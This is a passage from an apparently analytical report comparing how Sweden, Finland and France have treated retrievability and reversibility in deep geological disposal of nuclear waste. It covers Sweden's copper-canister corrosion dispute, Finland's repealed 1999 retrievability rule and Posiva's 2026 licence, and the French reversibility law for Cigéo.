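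SSM used about 30 outside experts or organisations in its review. By early 2014 it had sent SKB about 60 requests for more information, including a few for new research on the copper canister. By then SSM had discussed general corrosion of the copper with its experts, but had put off discussing localised corrosion until SKB answered the outstanding requests.

### Two opinions on the same day

SSM reviewed SKB's application under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka reviewed it under the Environmental Code. Both then advised the government, which made the decision.

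By the 2017 court hearings, a group of KTH researchers was predicting that the canisters would collapse within 1,000 years. According to SKB's summary of their submission (SKB, 2017), they argued that copper corrodes in pure water far faster than established science predicts and that radiation speeds up corrosion. SKB answered that it had already supplied extensive evidence on these points, much of it published in scientific journals.

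The Land and Environment Court (2018) gave its opinion on 23 January 2018. It called SKB's investigation thorough and accepted the site, the bedrock and the clay. It did not accept the evidence on the canister. The court found significant uncertainty about five things:

- general corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion caused by sulphide, in which the metal cracks under load
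- hydrogen embrittlement
- the effect of radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement

SKB's safety assessment had left out the first four and covered the fifth only to a limited extent. The second and third also involved the "sauna effect", in which heat from the fuel evaporates groundwater and may leave salts behind near the canister. In the Swedish original, Mark- och miljödomstolen's *Sammanfattning av yttrande* (2018), the court called the uncertainty about this effect small, but the unofficial English translation omits "small".

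The court put a heavy burden of proof on SKB and asked whether the uncertainties missing from the assessment were large enough to matter. It did not decide that Hultqvist and Szakálos were right. SKB's calculated risk was well below SSM's limit, which left some room for error, but the court thought the five uncertainties together were too serious for it to conclude that the repository met the limit. It required full evidence of safety for the first 1,000 years and would tolerate small uncertainties over 100,000 years and beyond. The predicted collapse within 1,000 years therefore fell in the period when the court's standard was strictest.

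The court also refused to consider any research that SKB might do after the government's decision. It ruled that the repository was permissible only if SKB first produced evidence that it would be safe despite the uncertainties about the canister. At a minimum, SKB had to reconsider those uncertainties, include any that remained in its assessment and recalculate the risk. All six members of the court agreed.

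On the same day, SSM recommended that the government grant the licence. SSM concluded in *Yttrande över ansökningar om tillstånd till anläggningar för slutligt omhändertagande* (2018) that KBS-3 had the potential to meet the authority's requirements for long-term safety. As it developed the design, SKB would have to deal with the technical questions that SSM had identified. SSM proposed that it should have to approve a preliminary safety report before construction, a renewed one before trial operation and a supplemented one before routine operation. The law also requires a full safety review at least every ten years.

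Miles Goldstick, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaigner, summed up the court's opinion as "no, unless" and SSM's as "yes, providing". According to his *Irradiated Nuclear Reactor Fuel Management in Sweden* (2019), no other court of law in the world had reviewed such a project. The judges and the regulator may not have read the science very differently. The court wanted the evidence before the decision, while SSM was content to see it before each later step. SSM's *Yttrande över ansökan från Svensk Kärnbränslehantering AB om tillstånd enligt miljöbalken* (2016) had already told the court that SKB could deal with some technical questions after the government's decision.

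SSM's approach works only if SSM is willing to refuse a later approval, when SKB will have spent much more money and Sweden will have no other repository ready. The court's approach avoids that pressure, but it would not work for every part of a project that takes 70 years from the start of construction to closure. The court recognised this and was willing to leave the details of closure until later, because that work is far off and the technology will develop. It was not willing to do the same for the canister, because everything else depends on it.

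### Responsibility after closure

The court's second condition was that someone clarify who has long-term responsibility for the repository under the Environmental Code. It held that disposal continues as an activity after the repository is sealed, so SKB's liability under the Code has no time limit. The Council (Kärnavfallsrådet) had also told the court, in *Mark- och miljödomstolens frågor vid huvudförhandling den 5 september 2017* (2017), that closure does not end the activity.

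SKB's unlimited duty would be of little use if the company no longer existed, and the court saw no evidence that it would have the resources to respond to demands hundreds or thousands of years after closure. The municipality of Östhammar, which includes Forsmark, refused to take ultimate responsibility, and under the rules then, neither the licensing authority nor the regulator could assign it to the state. SKB's *Information för konsulter* (2018), a notice to its consultants, confirmed that no law settled the matter and that a government inquiry was looking into it. In 2020 the Riksdag amended the Nuclear Activities Act to give the state last-resort responsibility for a geological repository after closure.

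A state guarantee determines who would have to act if copper turned out to corrode quickly, but it does not make the canister more durable. The court treated the two conditions separately, so a guarantee could not make up for missing evidence about the copper.

### From the supplement to the building site

In June 2018 the government invited SKB to respond to the court's opinion, and SKB did so in April 2019. Its *Komplettering och yttrande* reported that SKB had investigated the processes the court had listed. The calculated radiation dose was still below the level that corresponds to SSM's risk limit, so SKB considered its earlier conclusion confirmed. The court had asked for this kind of evidence, but it came from the applicant, and the court's objection had been that SKB's calculations left too much out.

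The critics were not persuaded. In *Analys av kärnbränsleförvarsfrågan efter mark- och miljödomstolens yttrande till regeringen* (2018), Szakalos and colleagues had already stressed to the ministry that the repository was permissible only if the corrosion investigations had a favourable outcome. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and MKG, which reviews nuclear waste plans on behalf of environmental groups, commented jointly on the supplement. They concentrated on the Environmental Code because they believed the government first had to decide whether the repository was permissible under that law. This made tactical as well as legal sense, since the court's objections also arose under the Code.

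On 27 January 2022 the government announced permits for the repository at Forsmark and the encapsulation plant at Oskarshamn (Radwaste Solutions, *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant*, 2022). The case then went back to the court, which granted an environmental permit on 24 October 2024. Because the government had already decided that the repository was permissible, the court only had to issue the permit and set conditions. Its decision therefore does not show a change of mind about copper.

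SKB broke ground on 15 January 2025. Work since then has been preparation above ground, according to Östhammars kommun (2026), whose update covers the period to 29 September 2026. SKB has felled trees, filled in an area of water and begun building a rock dump, a water treatment plant and a bridge for transporting the canisters. It cannot start excavating the repository until SSM approves the preliminary safety report, which SKB submitted in January 2025. In December 2025, during SSM's review, SKB revised its main report on safety after closure, *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022).

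In February 2026 SSM proposed extra conditions that would take effect before it decides on the safety report. According to Östhammars kommun, they mainly concern investigation programmes related to adapting the repository to the rock and using certain materials. One covers how SKB handles information before final closure, which the court had also raised. In June 2026 the government approved the continuation of the industry's wider research programme on nuclear waste (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

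Opposition continues. The German newspaper taz reports in *Schweden schwört auf Kupferkapseln* (2026) that some corrosion experts fear leaks after as little as 100 years. Greenpeace accused the government that issued the permit of serving the nuclear lobby. The environmental group Milkas (2025) also objects to the bedrock, arguing that rock containing water gives too little protection against water flowing upwards. Goldstick thinks that neither the copper nor the clay will work unless the other works optimally. SKB is less pessimistic and expects canisters to keep contributing to safety even where the clay has eroded.

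### What a retrievability requirement would have changed

The court, SSM and the government treated the dispute as a question of evidence, and none of them relied on retrieval to resolve it. The court asked for better evidence and a clear allocation of responsibility. The four licence conditions that SSM proposed concerned conformity with the application and the approval of safety reports. The government issued its permit after SKB had supplied more evidence, although the researchers who raised the objection did not accept SKB's conclusions.

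A legal requirement for retrievability before closure would have changed little, because SKB had already set itself one. It would have helped against corrosion only if there were a way to detect that the copper was corroding. If corrosion proceeds evenly, a canister that loses its five centimetres of copper in 300 years loses about 8 millimetres in the first 50, roughly the time the oldest canisters will spend underground before closure. Anyone who dug up that canister would notice the loss. A canister that lasts 100,000 years loses only about a fortieth of a millimetre in the same time, which would be hard to distinguish from the corrosion that oxygen causes at the start.

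Sampling during operation could expose the fast corrosion that the KTH researchers predicted, but not a slower fault that would still break the safety case. Even a good result would need careful interpretation. The clay around some canisters may take a very long time to become saturated, so a clean canister from a dry hole would be weak evidence about one in wet clay. Pits and cracks grow unevenly, and embrittlement can occur without any loss of copper. Sampling before closure could not detect clay erosion after an ice age, whatever the rules.

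Test canisters that crews can remove and cut open, along with instruments in the clay, would provide more information than a general right to retrieve. The court recommended closer study of monitoring before and after closure, including how the clay takes up water and whether oxygen enters the tunnels. It also wanted SSM to have the power to apply for a review of the environmental permit, since its conditions might prove inadequate soon after the first canisters go down. A review could stop further emplacement, which would be far cheaper after 100 canisters than after several thousand.

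If crews found fast corrosion late in the operating period, retrieval would be a much bigger job than removing one canister with a bad weld. All 6,000 canisters use the same copper, so the operator might have to remove every one, along with the clay and tunnel backfill. It would then need storage for about 12,000 tonnes of waste and a new canister design. Provisions for easier access would help only with the digging.

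The environmental organisations also prefer solutions other than a retrievability requirement. The alternatives that Goldstick lists for further study include dry storage, which people would have to monitor closely, and very deep boreholes, which would need little monitoring. People who distrust the copper can consistently want the fuel kept within reach or buried much deeper. They all think SKB has not proved that its canister will work, and a retrievability requirement would not answer that objection.

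## Finland: a retrievability requirement adopted in 1999 and repealed in 2008

Unlike Sweden, Finland made retrievability a legal requirement. On 25 March 1999 the government issued Decision 478/1999 on the safety of spent fuel disposal, which obliged the developer to keep the canisters retrievable. It repealed the decision with effect from 1 December 2008, before Posiva had a licence to build the repository, so no spent fuel was disposed of while the rule was in force. The rule still affected Posiva's planning, and part of it continued after the repeal through a separate decision about Olkiluoto.

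Posiva applied for approval of the project in May 1999, two months after the government issued the rule. Finnish law requires several approvals for such a project. The government first makes a decision-in-principle that the facility is in society's overall interest, and Parliament has to ratify it. The developer then needs a construction licence and later an operating licence. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK, reviews safety before each approval.

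### Section 7 of the 1999 decision

Section 7 required planners to let the fuel's radioactivity fall in interim storage, to use the best available technology and not to delay disposal unnecessarily. Another sentence in the section required them to ensure that long-term safety did not depend on monitoring the site, and to keep the canisters retrievable "to provide for such development of technology that makes it a preferred option". *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility* (Ruokola, 2000) reproduces that sentence in English as part of STUK's appraisal of the project.

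The Finnish wording is slightly different. In *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 6/2001 vp* (2001), the Finnish Parliament's Economic Affairs Committee describes the rule as requiring that people be able to open the repository if advanced technology makes that appropriate. The difference hardly matters in practice, since people would usually open a repository to reach the canisters.

One sentence could require both things because the condition on monitoring limits what safety may depend on, while the condition on retrievability keeps retrieval possible in case people later want it. A sealed repository can protect people without any attention, and a society with mining equipment can still reach the waste.

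The rule resembles the Swedish principle of 1987, that controls and corrective measures should be unnecessary but not impossible. But the Finnish government made its rule binding, and STUK interpreted it to mean that retrieval had to be more than barely possible. It had to be technically feasible "with reasonable resources", even after closure. The rule falls between the weak and strong senses of retrievability, because the design had to meet this standard but Posiva did not have to add anything to it for retrieval.

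STUK also limited the requirement by specifying that neither measures to make retrieval easier nor monitoring after closure should impair long-term safety. In practice, retrievability would last only as long as the engineered barriers effectively contained the radioactive material. The 1999 decision required the barriers to prevent releases into the rock for at least several thousand years, so retrieval could remain possible for that long.

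Because of the time limit, STUK's interpretation covered retrieval with reasonable resources only while a canister still worked. A crew retrieving a leaking canister would face contaminated clay and rock, with no assurance that reasonable resources would be enough. The rule was therefore much more useful to a society that wanted intact canisters back for some other use than as a remedy for failed ones. This is consistent with the sentence itself, which gives better technology as the reason for retrieval and does not mention faults.

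### STUK's appraisal in 2000

STUK published its appraisal in March 2000, after consulting ten international experts and several Finnish institutes. It found no safety reason to refuse the decision-in-principle. It noted that retrievability had not originally been a basis for the design, which engineers in Sweden and Finland had been developing for about 20 years. Posiva met the new rule by examining its existing design. In a 1999 study, it concluded that crews could retrieve canisters with reasonable effort, using much the same technology as for building and operating the repository.

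STUK accepted this. It concluded that people could retrieve the waste and manage it differently at any phase of the project, including after closure, but thought it "highly unlikely" that safety would be the reason for doing so.

Two other STUK findings support that judgement. STUK expected the barriers to last as long as needed, and it did not think their failure would severely harm the environment, whether caused by rock movement after an ice age or by human action. If the remaining barriers are sufficient after a canister fails, digging up the repository would expose workers to radiation for little benefit.

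But when STUK made this judgement in 2000, it acknowledged that Posiva had not yet demonstrated safety with the certainty that a construction licence would require. Posiva had recently made its first full-scale canister of copper and iron, and the microstructure was not good enough. STUK's confidence therefore rested partly on development work that Posiva still had to do. The papers that started the Swedish dispute over copper corrosion appeared seven years after STUK's judgement.

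A problem in a closed repository might also go unnoticed, which is a less reassuring reason to think that nobody would retrieve canisters on safety grounds. STUK saw no way to monitor canisters directly in water-saturated crystalline rock without impairing safety.

STUK thought the most likely reason for retrieving the fuel would be that it had become attractive as a raw material, in which case the decision would depend on whether retrieval was profitable. It did not expect this soon, because rapid worldwide growth in nuclear power would be needed, along with new types of reactor that use uranium more efficiently. Development of those reactors had declined almost to the level of basic research. STUK advised against waiting for such growth, since Finnish organisations could not influence it. Some kind of deep repository would be necessary anyway, because reprocessing leaves high-level waste.

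In the same statement, STUK listed the repository's inaccessibility among the essential features of Posiva's concept. Some members of the Swedish Parliament argued that year that a repository could not be both inaccessible and retrievable. STUK seems to have meant that the fuel should be out of reach of a thief or a careless driller but retrievable by a state willing to excavate the tunnels again. The standard of reasonable resources allows for that difference.

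STUK wanted the operator to backfill the deposition tunnels promptly, but said some main tunnels and shafts could stay open after the last canister was in place if people wanted to monitor the repository or make retrieval easier. The rule still prohibited unnecessary delay, so anyone who wanted the shafts left open would have had to justify it.

The Eduskunta committee thought that anyone who wanted to reuse the fuel should pay to retrieve it, and that the state would incur no costs after closure because nobody should need to open the repository for safety reasons. For disposal itself, the committee wanted the electricity users of the time to cover the whole cost. Nuclear companies were paying into a state fund, which held about 6.6 billion marks (roughly 1.1 billion euros) at the end of 2000. But if STUK was wrong and canisters failed after closure, future taxpayers would have to pay for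 retrieval, with no money set aside for it.

### Public acceptance and the origin of the rule

If the designers had not planned for retrieval and the regulator saw little safety reason for it, the demand probably came from elsewhere. In *Opening up or closing down radioactive waste management policy*, Lehtonen compares the debates in Finland, France and the United Kingdom and finds that calls for reversibility and retrievability came mainly from civil society and politicians. These calls led to technical and administrative measures to varying degrees. The finding covers all three countries and does not identify who wanted the Finnish clause of 1999.

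The timing also suggests that politics played a part. Posiva needed the support of two elected bodies. Under the Nuclear Energy Act, the government could approve the repository only if the municipality of Eurajoki, which includes Olkiluoto, was in favour, and parliament could then accept or overturn the government's decision but not amend it. According to *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (Finnish Government, 2000), Posiva wrote that its concept would free future generations from having to manage the fuel, and that the fuel could also be brought back to the surface. Such a promise could reassure people who were uneasy about an irreversible step, and it was easy for Posiva to make because the design already allowed retrieval.

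However, the clause's stated purpose is technological, and STUK and the parliamentary committee both took that purpose seriously, discussing retrieval mainly in terms of reprocessing and its profitability. The government may have wanted both to keep the fuel available and to reassure the public. A political origin is likely but unproven. Safety is easier to rule out as the main motive, since neither the clause nor STUK's explanation of it presents retrieval as a way to correct a failure.

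### The decision-in-principle

The government issued its decision-in-principle on 21 December 2000, and Parliament ratified it in May 2001. The decision allowed for up to about 4,000 tonnes of spent fuel from the existing reactors. It repeated the 1999 rule on retrieval and also required Posiva to submit detailed plans for reopening the repository before the government granted any construction licence. The plans had to cover the technology, the safety of the work and the factors that might affect it, and include an up-to-date cost estimate. None of this was to reduce long-term safety.

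Much more of the flexibility came from the licensing procedure than from the plans for reopening. The decision's immediate effect was to let Posiva build an underground research facility and study the site in detail. The decision would lapse if Posiva did not apply for a construction licence within 15 years, and Posiva had no right to compensation if the government refused the licence. The government would consider society's overall interest again at the later licensing stages. Meanwhile, the ministry could order the nuclear companies to follow the development of other methods and report on whether Posiva's was still appropriate.

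The Eduskunta committee also wanted a government report on new research and technical developments before the construction licence. It thought the project's gradual progress would leave time to choose a different treatment for the fuel if needed. NEA recommends hold points like these, and they do not conflict with long-term safety because they all come before any fuel is underground.

Still, stopping was harder than the procedure suggests. Ruokola records STUK's warning that a long delay or suspension would raise costs and make it hard to keep the necessary expertise, especially if Finland built no more reactors. The parliamentary committee preferred to continue with disposal because long-term storage needs constant maintenance and supervision. These were good reasons to proceed, but they also meant that each approval made the next one more likely, even though the government remained legally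 free to refuse.

### The 2008 decree

Finland's *Government Decree (736/2008) on the safety of disposal of nuclear waste* repealed the 1999 decision and a 1991 decision on waste from reactor operations, and replaced both with a single set of rules. Section 10 keeps much of section 7 of the 1999 decision, including interim storage, high-quality technology and the ban on unnecessary delay, but it omits the retrievability clause, which no other section replaces.

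Passive safety, the other half of the 1999 sentence, remained a legal requirement because Parliament amended the Nuclear Energy Act in the same year to require that long-term safety not depend on surveillance of the site. The decree also requires the rooms holding the waste to be deep enough that they are difficult to enter, but it does not require that the waste be retrievable.

The decree does not explain the omission. It may have resulted from merging the two sets of rules. A clause about retrieving canisters when technology improves makes sense for spent fuel, which still contains most of its energy, but not for contaminated filters and clothing. The government may also have thought the clause did not belong in a safety decree, since STUK's view was that the reason for retrieval would be economic. Or it may have considered the clause redundant, because Posiva's design already complied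 and the decision-in-principle required plans for reopening. These are inferences from the texts, and more than one could be right.

None of them implies that the government had come to see retrievability as dangerous. The repeal removed the requirement but did not prohibit Posiva from meeting it voluntarily.

### What still applied to Olkiluoto

The decision-in-principle for Olkiluoto refers to retrievability as a requirement of the 1999 decision, which the government later repealed. It added a duty to submit plans and a cost estimate before the construction licence. The Swedish Council was therefore only partly right when it wrote in 2010 that the decision-in-principle had kept the retrievability requirement in place.

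The government's decision can arguably be read more broadly, because it approved the facility's main operating principles as Posiva's application described them, and the application described canisters that crews could retrieve in every phase. If Posiva had switched to a design that ruled out retrieval, it might have had trouble showing that this was still the approved facility.

STUK's review of the construction licence application was close to the broader reading. STUK (2015) noted that the 2008 decree imposed no requirements on opening the repository, but referred to a requirement in the decision-in-principle that the repository can be reopened and the waste retrieved. It assessed Posiva's plans in a chapter on other requirements, separately from safety after closure. It also said that disposal is meant to isolate the fuel and that making the repository easier to open is not an aim.

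Posiva's application explained how to open the repository and retrieve canisters at different stages of disposal and after closure, and estimated the cost. It noted that retrieval would be complicated because the fuel would have heated the surrounding rock and workers would need protection from radiation. As in 2000, the retrieval plans covered only the period in which the canisters would almost certainly still be leak-tight.

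STUK concluded that crews could open the repository and retrieve the canisters safely with current working methods, and that this option did not jeopardise safety after closure. It was also satisfied with the technique that Posiva and SKB developed for removing the clay with salt water.

STUK's review of an alternative design suggests that retrievability had little effect on engineering choices. Posiva had asked for permission to use KBS-3H, the horizontal variant of KBS-3, with holes up to 300 metres long. STUK reports that Posiva expected lower costs, less excavation and easier quality control, but also greater sensitivity to rock movement and a risk that leaking water would distribute the clay unevenly. Retrieval is not listed as an advantage or a disadvantage. Yet a canister at the far end of such a hole would presumably be out of reach until crews had removed the ones in front of it,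 and SKB had earlier counted difficult retrieval as a disadvantage of its Long Tunnels design.

STUK traced Posiva's specific duty to the decision-in-principle, not to any safety rule in force in 2015. Posiva fulfilled that duty by submitting its plans, and from then on retrievability at Olkiluoto seems to have depended mainly on the design.

### The operating licence of 2026

Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline several times. On 4 August 2026 STUK announced that the facility met the safety requirements. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), STUK proposed several licence conditions that would bring forward the periodic safety assessment and require Posiva to update the long-term safety case and supplement some of its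 disposal plans. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said Posiva had to learn from its first experience of operating the facility and improve safety as necessary.

On 22 October 2026 the government granted the licence, which Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) describes as the first in the world for the final disposal of spent fuel. It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Within ten years Posiva must give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case. The 2008 decree had required the safety case to be updated every 15 years unless a licence specified otherwise. The World Nuclear News article mentions no condition on retrieval, but it may not list every condition.

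Posiva plans to emplace at most 60 canisters a year, so by the ten-year review it could have buried no more than about 600, less than a fifth of the total. Retrieving them from backfilled tunnels would be a very large job, but Posiva could still change its methods before burying the rest.

Disposal is due to continue until the 2120s, after which Posiva will backfill and close the repository. The first canisters could therefore lie behind backfill for about a century before closure, roughly twice as long as under SKB's 2008 plan for Sweden. Posiva applied for a licence that would run only to the end of 2070. If the government granted that period, a later government will have to decide whether disposal continues, drawing on several decades of operating experience.

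After closure, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state. The licence requires Posiva to specify and store the essential data on disposal so that the state can use them. Anyone who wanted to retrieve a canister from the sealed repository would need those records.

No spent fuel had gone into the repository when the government granted the licence. Posiva still has to finish commissioning tests, and it cannot start operating until STUK has inspected the facility. In August 2026 Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, was aiming to be ready by the end of the year. In October the company gave no date for the first canister.

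## France: reversibility required by law at Cigéo

Finland dropped the retrievability clause from its safety rules in 2008, but French law requires any deep repository to be reversible. France's parliament passed three laws on radioactive waste between 1991 and 2016, and the last two included this requirement. So far it applies to one project, Cigéo (Centre industriel de stockage géologique). Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, wants to build it near Bure, on the border between the departments of Meuse and Haute-Marne in eastern France. It would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste in a clay layer about 500 metres down.

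Cigéo would take different waste from the Finnish and Swedish repositories. France reprocesses its spent fuel, and French law counts a radioactive substance as waste only if nobody plans or envisages a later use for it, so spent fuel waiting for reprocessing is a "material". Cigéo would take the leftover high-level waste, melted into glass, and long-lived intermediate-level waste, such as the metal parts of fuel assemblies. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), these two categories make up 3 per cent of the volume of French radioactive waste and more than 99 per cent of its radioactivity.

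STUK thought the energy in the fuel was the most likely reason to reopen a Finnish repository. That reason hardly applies to French glass waste, because reprocessing has already removed the uranium and plutonium. The French case for retrieval therefore has to rest on the chance of better treatment, on caution, or on letting later generations decide for themselves.

### The laws of 1991, 2006 and 2016

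France's first law on radioactive waste, *Loi n° 91-1381 du 30/12/91* (AIDA, 1991), did not require reversibility. Article 4 set up a research programme of up to 15 years on three options: separating and transmuting the long-lived elements, "reversible or irreversible" deep disposal, and long-term surface storage.

Article 2 was stricter, though it concerned dangerous products in general. Permits to put them in deep geological layers could run only for a limited time, and the operator had to take the products out when the permit expired, unless a later law allowed an unlimited permit. Read literally, this rule would have made a radioactive waste repository a kind of underground store. Parliament exempted radioactive waste from it in 2006.

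By then Andra, the Atomic Energy Commission, the safety authority (ASN) and two evaluation bodies had concluded that surface storage carried long-term risks that deep disposal would avoid. The 2006 law kept all three lines of research but described the second simply as reversible deep disposal. Parliament expected a licence application to be under review in 2015 and a repository to be operating in 2025 (ASN, 2011).

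The same law introduced the rule that the licence to create a repository must set a minimum period, no shorter than 100 years, during which disposal stays reversible. Only a further law can authorise final closure. The 2006 text left the conditions of reversibility to another law, which Parliament had to pass before the government could license the repository (text reproduced in Conseil constitutionnel, *Stockage en couche géologique profonde des déchets radioactifs*, 2023).

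In 2016, Parliament defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating a repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and change how the waste is managed. Andra must provide it through gradual construction, an adaptable design and flexible operation, so that the project can adopt new technology and adjust to changes in the amount and type of waste. Reversibility includes being able to retrieve waste packages "in ways and for a time consistent with" the plan for operating and closing the repository.

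The French definition is close to NEA's broad sense of reversibility, in which retrieval is one part. An earlier text in the Sénat had defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations to go back on decisions. Under the final wording, a generation that continues the project is also exercising reversibility. The retrieval clause is also looser than the old Finnish rule. STUK required that canisters be retrievable with reasonable resources even after closure, whereas the French clause doesn't specify a level of effort and lets retrieval become harder as closure proceeds.

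French law also defines disposal as placing waste in a facility without intending to take it out later. Andra, like SKB and Posiva, therefore has no plan to retrieve its packages. But French law requires keeping the means to retrieve them for a time, and making a series of decisions about whether to continue disposal.

### The decisions before closure

The 2016 law spreads the project over several decisions, and reversibility enters into each of them.

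| Step | Who decides | What the law requires on reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Creation licence | The government, by decree | The licence sets the minimum period, at least 100 years |
| Pilot phase | The safety authority | Every package stays easily retrievable, and Andra carries out retrieval trials |
| Full operation | The safety authority, after the government has presented a bill on reversibility | The authority cannot license a repository that does not guarantee it |
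| Operation | Andra and the state | Reviews at least every five years |
| Final closure | Parliament, by law | None stated after closure |

Before the first step, Andra must study the rock in an underground laboratory and hold a public debate. A national evaluation commission, the safety authority, the local authorities and the parliamentary office for science and technology then examine the application. The same bodies review the results of the pilot phase. Andra must update its operating plan every five years in consultation with the public.

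The pilot phase is the most demanding of these steps for Andra, because it is the only one in which the law requires all packages to be easy to retrieve. Retrieval trials are also compulsory. Two members of the Swedish regulator's staff wanted retrieval to be demonstrated before SKB could site or build a repository, but this never became a rule. France does require a demonstration, but after construction has begun.

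Parliament's power at the end of the pilot phase is somewhat uncertain. Under the 2006 text, the government could issue the creation licence only once the law on reversibility was in force. In 2016 Parliament postponed that law, and the text now requires the government only to present a bill. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, Parliament must vote for disposal to continue before the safety authority can license full operation. That is the sensible reading, since a bill that Parliament could reject without consequence would be pointless, but the 2006 wording was clearer.

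If France gave up reprocessing, its spent fuel would become waste and need disposal. The law refers to such changes in energy policy, so adaptability requires Andra to be able to add unplanned waste as well as take waste out.

### Retrieving a package from a high-level waste cell

Cigéo would have two kinds of disposal cell. Intermediate-level waste would go into wide, concrete-lined tunnels, where remotely operated machines would stack the containers and could unstack them. High-level waste would go into horizontal tunnels less than a metre across and of the order of 100 metres long, bored into the clay from the side of an access gallery.

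A steel tube lines each of these narrow tunnels. It holds the clay back and keeps a small gap around the packages, which lie in a row inside it. Each package consists of glass in a stainless steel canister, inside a thicker steel container with ceramic pads on the outside to help it slide. To retrieve packages from a cell that is still open, crews would reverse the emplacement:

1. They check the air in the cell for hydrogen and radioactive gas, check the shape of the lining, and make sure the access gallery has power and ventilation.
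2. A vehicle brings a shielded cask to the mouth of the cell and docks with it, so that workers are protected when the shielding door opens.
3. A robot travels into the lining, grips the nearest package and pulls it back into the cask.
4. The vehicle takes the cask to the ramp or shaft that leads to the surface, where the package goes into a store.
5. The robot returns for the next package.

The packages come out in reverse order, so crews must empty the cell to reach the first one placed in it. If Andra has sealed the cell, they must remove the plug first. If it has backfilled the gallery, they must excavate that as well, and after final closure they would need a new way down from the surface.

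This retrieval method depends on the lining staying round and the gap staying clear. Clay creeps and presses harder on the steel over the decades, and rust can narrow the gap because it takes up more space than the metal it replaces. A jammed package would need heavier pulling equipment, or crews might have to cut out the lining around it. Trials during the pilot phase will show whether the robot works in a new cell, but they can show little about a lining that has been under load for 80 years.

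KBS-3 has no such gap. Crews pack bentonite around the canister when they emplace it, and they would have to remove the bentonite before pulling the canister out. Cigéo's high-level packages need no such buffer because the surrounding rock is itself a thick layer of clay, which slows water and holds back radioactive material. France can therefore wait before letting clay close in on the waste. Finland and Sweden cannot, because in fractured granite a canister left in an open hole would be surrounded by groundwater with nothing to protect it.

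### The safety costs of keeping access open

Keeping packages within reach creates problems that a repository sealed at once would not have, or would have to a smaller extent. The first is gas. Once the oxygen has gone, water corrodes steel and releases hydrogen:

3Fe + 4H₂O → Fe₃O₄ + 4H₂

This reaction produces a little over 500 cubic metres of hydrogen, measured at atmospheric pressure, from each tonne of iron. At the pressure of groundwater 500 metres down, the gas still fills more than 10 cubic metres, while the iron took up about an eighth of a cubic metre. The clay's low permeability is the reason for burying waste in it, but it also makes it hard for the hydrogen to escape. Andra therefore has to show that the gas will neither crack the rock nor drive contaminated water along the tunnels.

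Much of this steel is in the containers and would be there anyway. The lining adds more, and it is there largely to support the tunnel and keep the packages removable. In KBS-3, the iron is inside the copper shell and produces hydrogen only if the shell leaks.

The Belgian concerns about leaving clay galleries open for a century apply more directly to Cigéo than to a repository in granite, because clay of this kind contains pyrite, an iron sulphide that forms acid when it meets oxygen. Andra's design fills the space between the lining and the rock with an alkaline, cement-based grout, which is meant to neutralise the acid before it attacks the steel. The safety case also has to account for how the grout will behave over thousands of years.

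Keeping the tunnels open also prolongs ordinary industrial hazards such as fire, which matters most while people, machines and ventilation are underground. In 2018 the safety authority accepted most of Andra's safety options for Cigéo but had a reservation about packages of intermediate-level waste set in bitumen, which can heat up and burn.

Andra can reduce several of these drawbacks by sealing cells one at a time while keeping the main galleries open, but every seal makes retrieval harder. The law allows this compromise because it ties retrieval to the closure strategy. It also requires reversibility to respect the protection of public safety, health and the environment, so reversibility gives way if they conflict. NEA's waste committee took the same position in 2008, and SSM's advice in Sweden is consistent with it.

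Cigéo would take about a century to fill even without the 100-year minimum, partly because the hottest glass has to cool for decades at the surface first. The first Finnish canisters will also spend about a century in a repository that has not closed, although no law requires it. Posiva will put its canisters behind clay and backfill soon after emplacement, whereas Andra's packages could lie in a lined tunnel for as long as Andra chooses to leave the cell unsealed.

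### Why France chose reversibility

In the late 1980s Andra began investigating possible sites in four departments. Strong local protests led the government to suspend the work in 1990, and the 1991 law ended the deadlock. The law provided for research on alternatives before any decision, required consultation with local people and their elected representatives before anyone built an underground laboratory, and prohibited storing or disposing of waste in the laboratories.

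The idea of reversibility is older than those protests. Bernard Laponche, a physicist critical of the industry, traces it in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ* (2024) to the Castaing Commission, a group of experts who reviewed waste management in the early 1980s. He reports that the commission favoured deep disposal on condition that later generations could reverse the decision. Politicians took up the experts' condition when they needed it.

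When the National Assembly debated the 2006 bill, deputies with quite different views of nuclear power wanted the word "reversibility" in the text. Birraux and Brottes (2006), in *Amendement n° 6 Rect*, proposed the definition that became law, in which deep disposal takes place "in accordance with the principle of reversibility". Claude Birraux was the bill's rapporteur and a member of the governing party, and François Brottes was a Socialist. Paul (2006), in *Amendement n° 206*, proposed very similar wording for the Communist group.

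Some wanted the law to do more than state the principle of reversibility. In *Amendement n° 191*, Dumont proposed that the law guarantee that operators could take packages back once science made separation or transmutation possible. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale objected to Andra's 2005 description of reversible disposal. Andra had written that operators could run such a repository like a store, putting waste in and taking it out, or close it step by step until it was safe without human intervention. The amendment called it unacceptable, and a provocation to the people living nearby, that reversibility could become irreversibility in this way.

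Andra's description was accurate, though. Any passively safe repository has to close at some point, so the deputies who objected were in effect objecting to disposal. The government justified the rule more modestly, as a temporary and proportionate measure under the precautionary principle. Reversibility would let later generations decide how to manage the waste and when to close the repository, using experience from operating it. Like SKB, the government did not plan to rely on human intervention after closure, and it expected the clay to limit the risks for very long periods.

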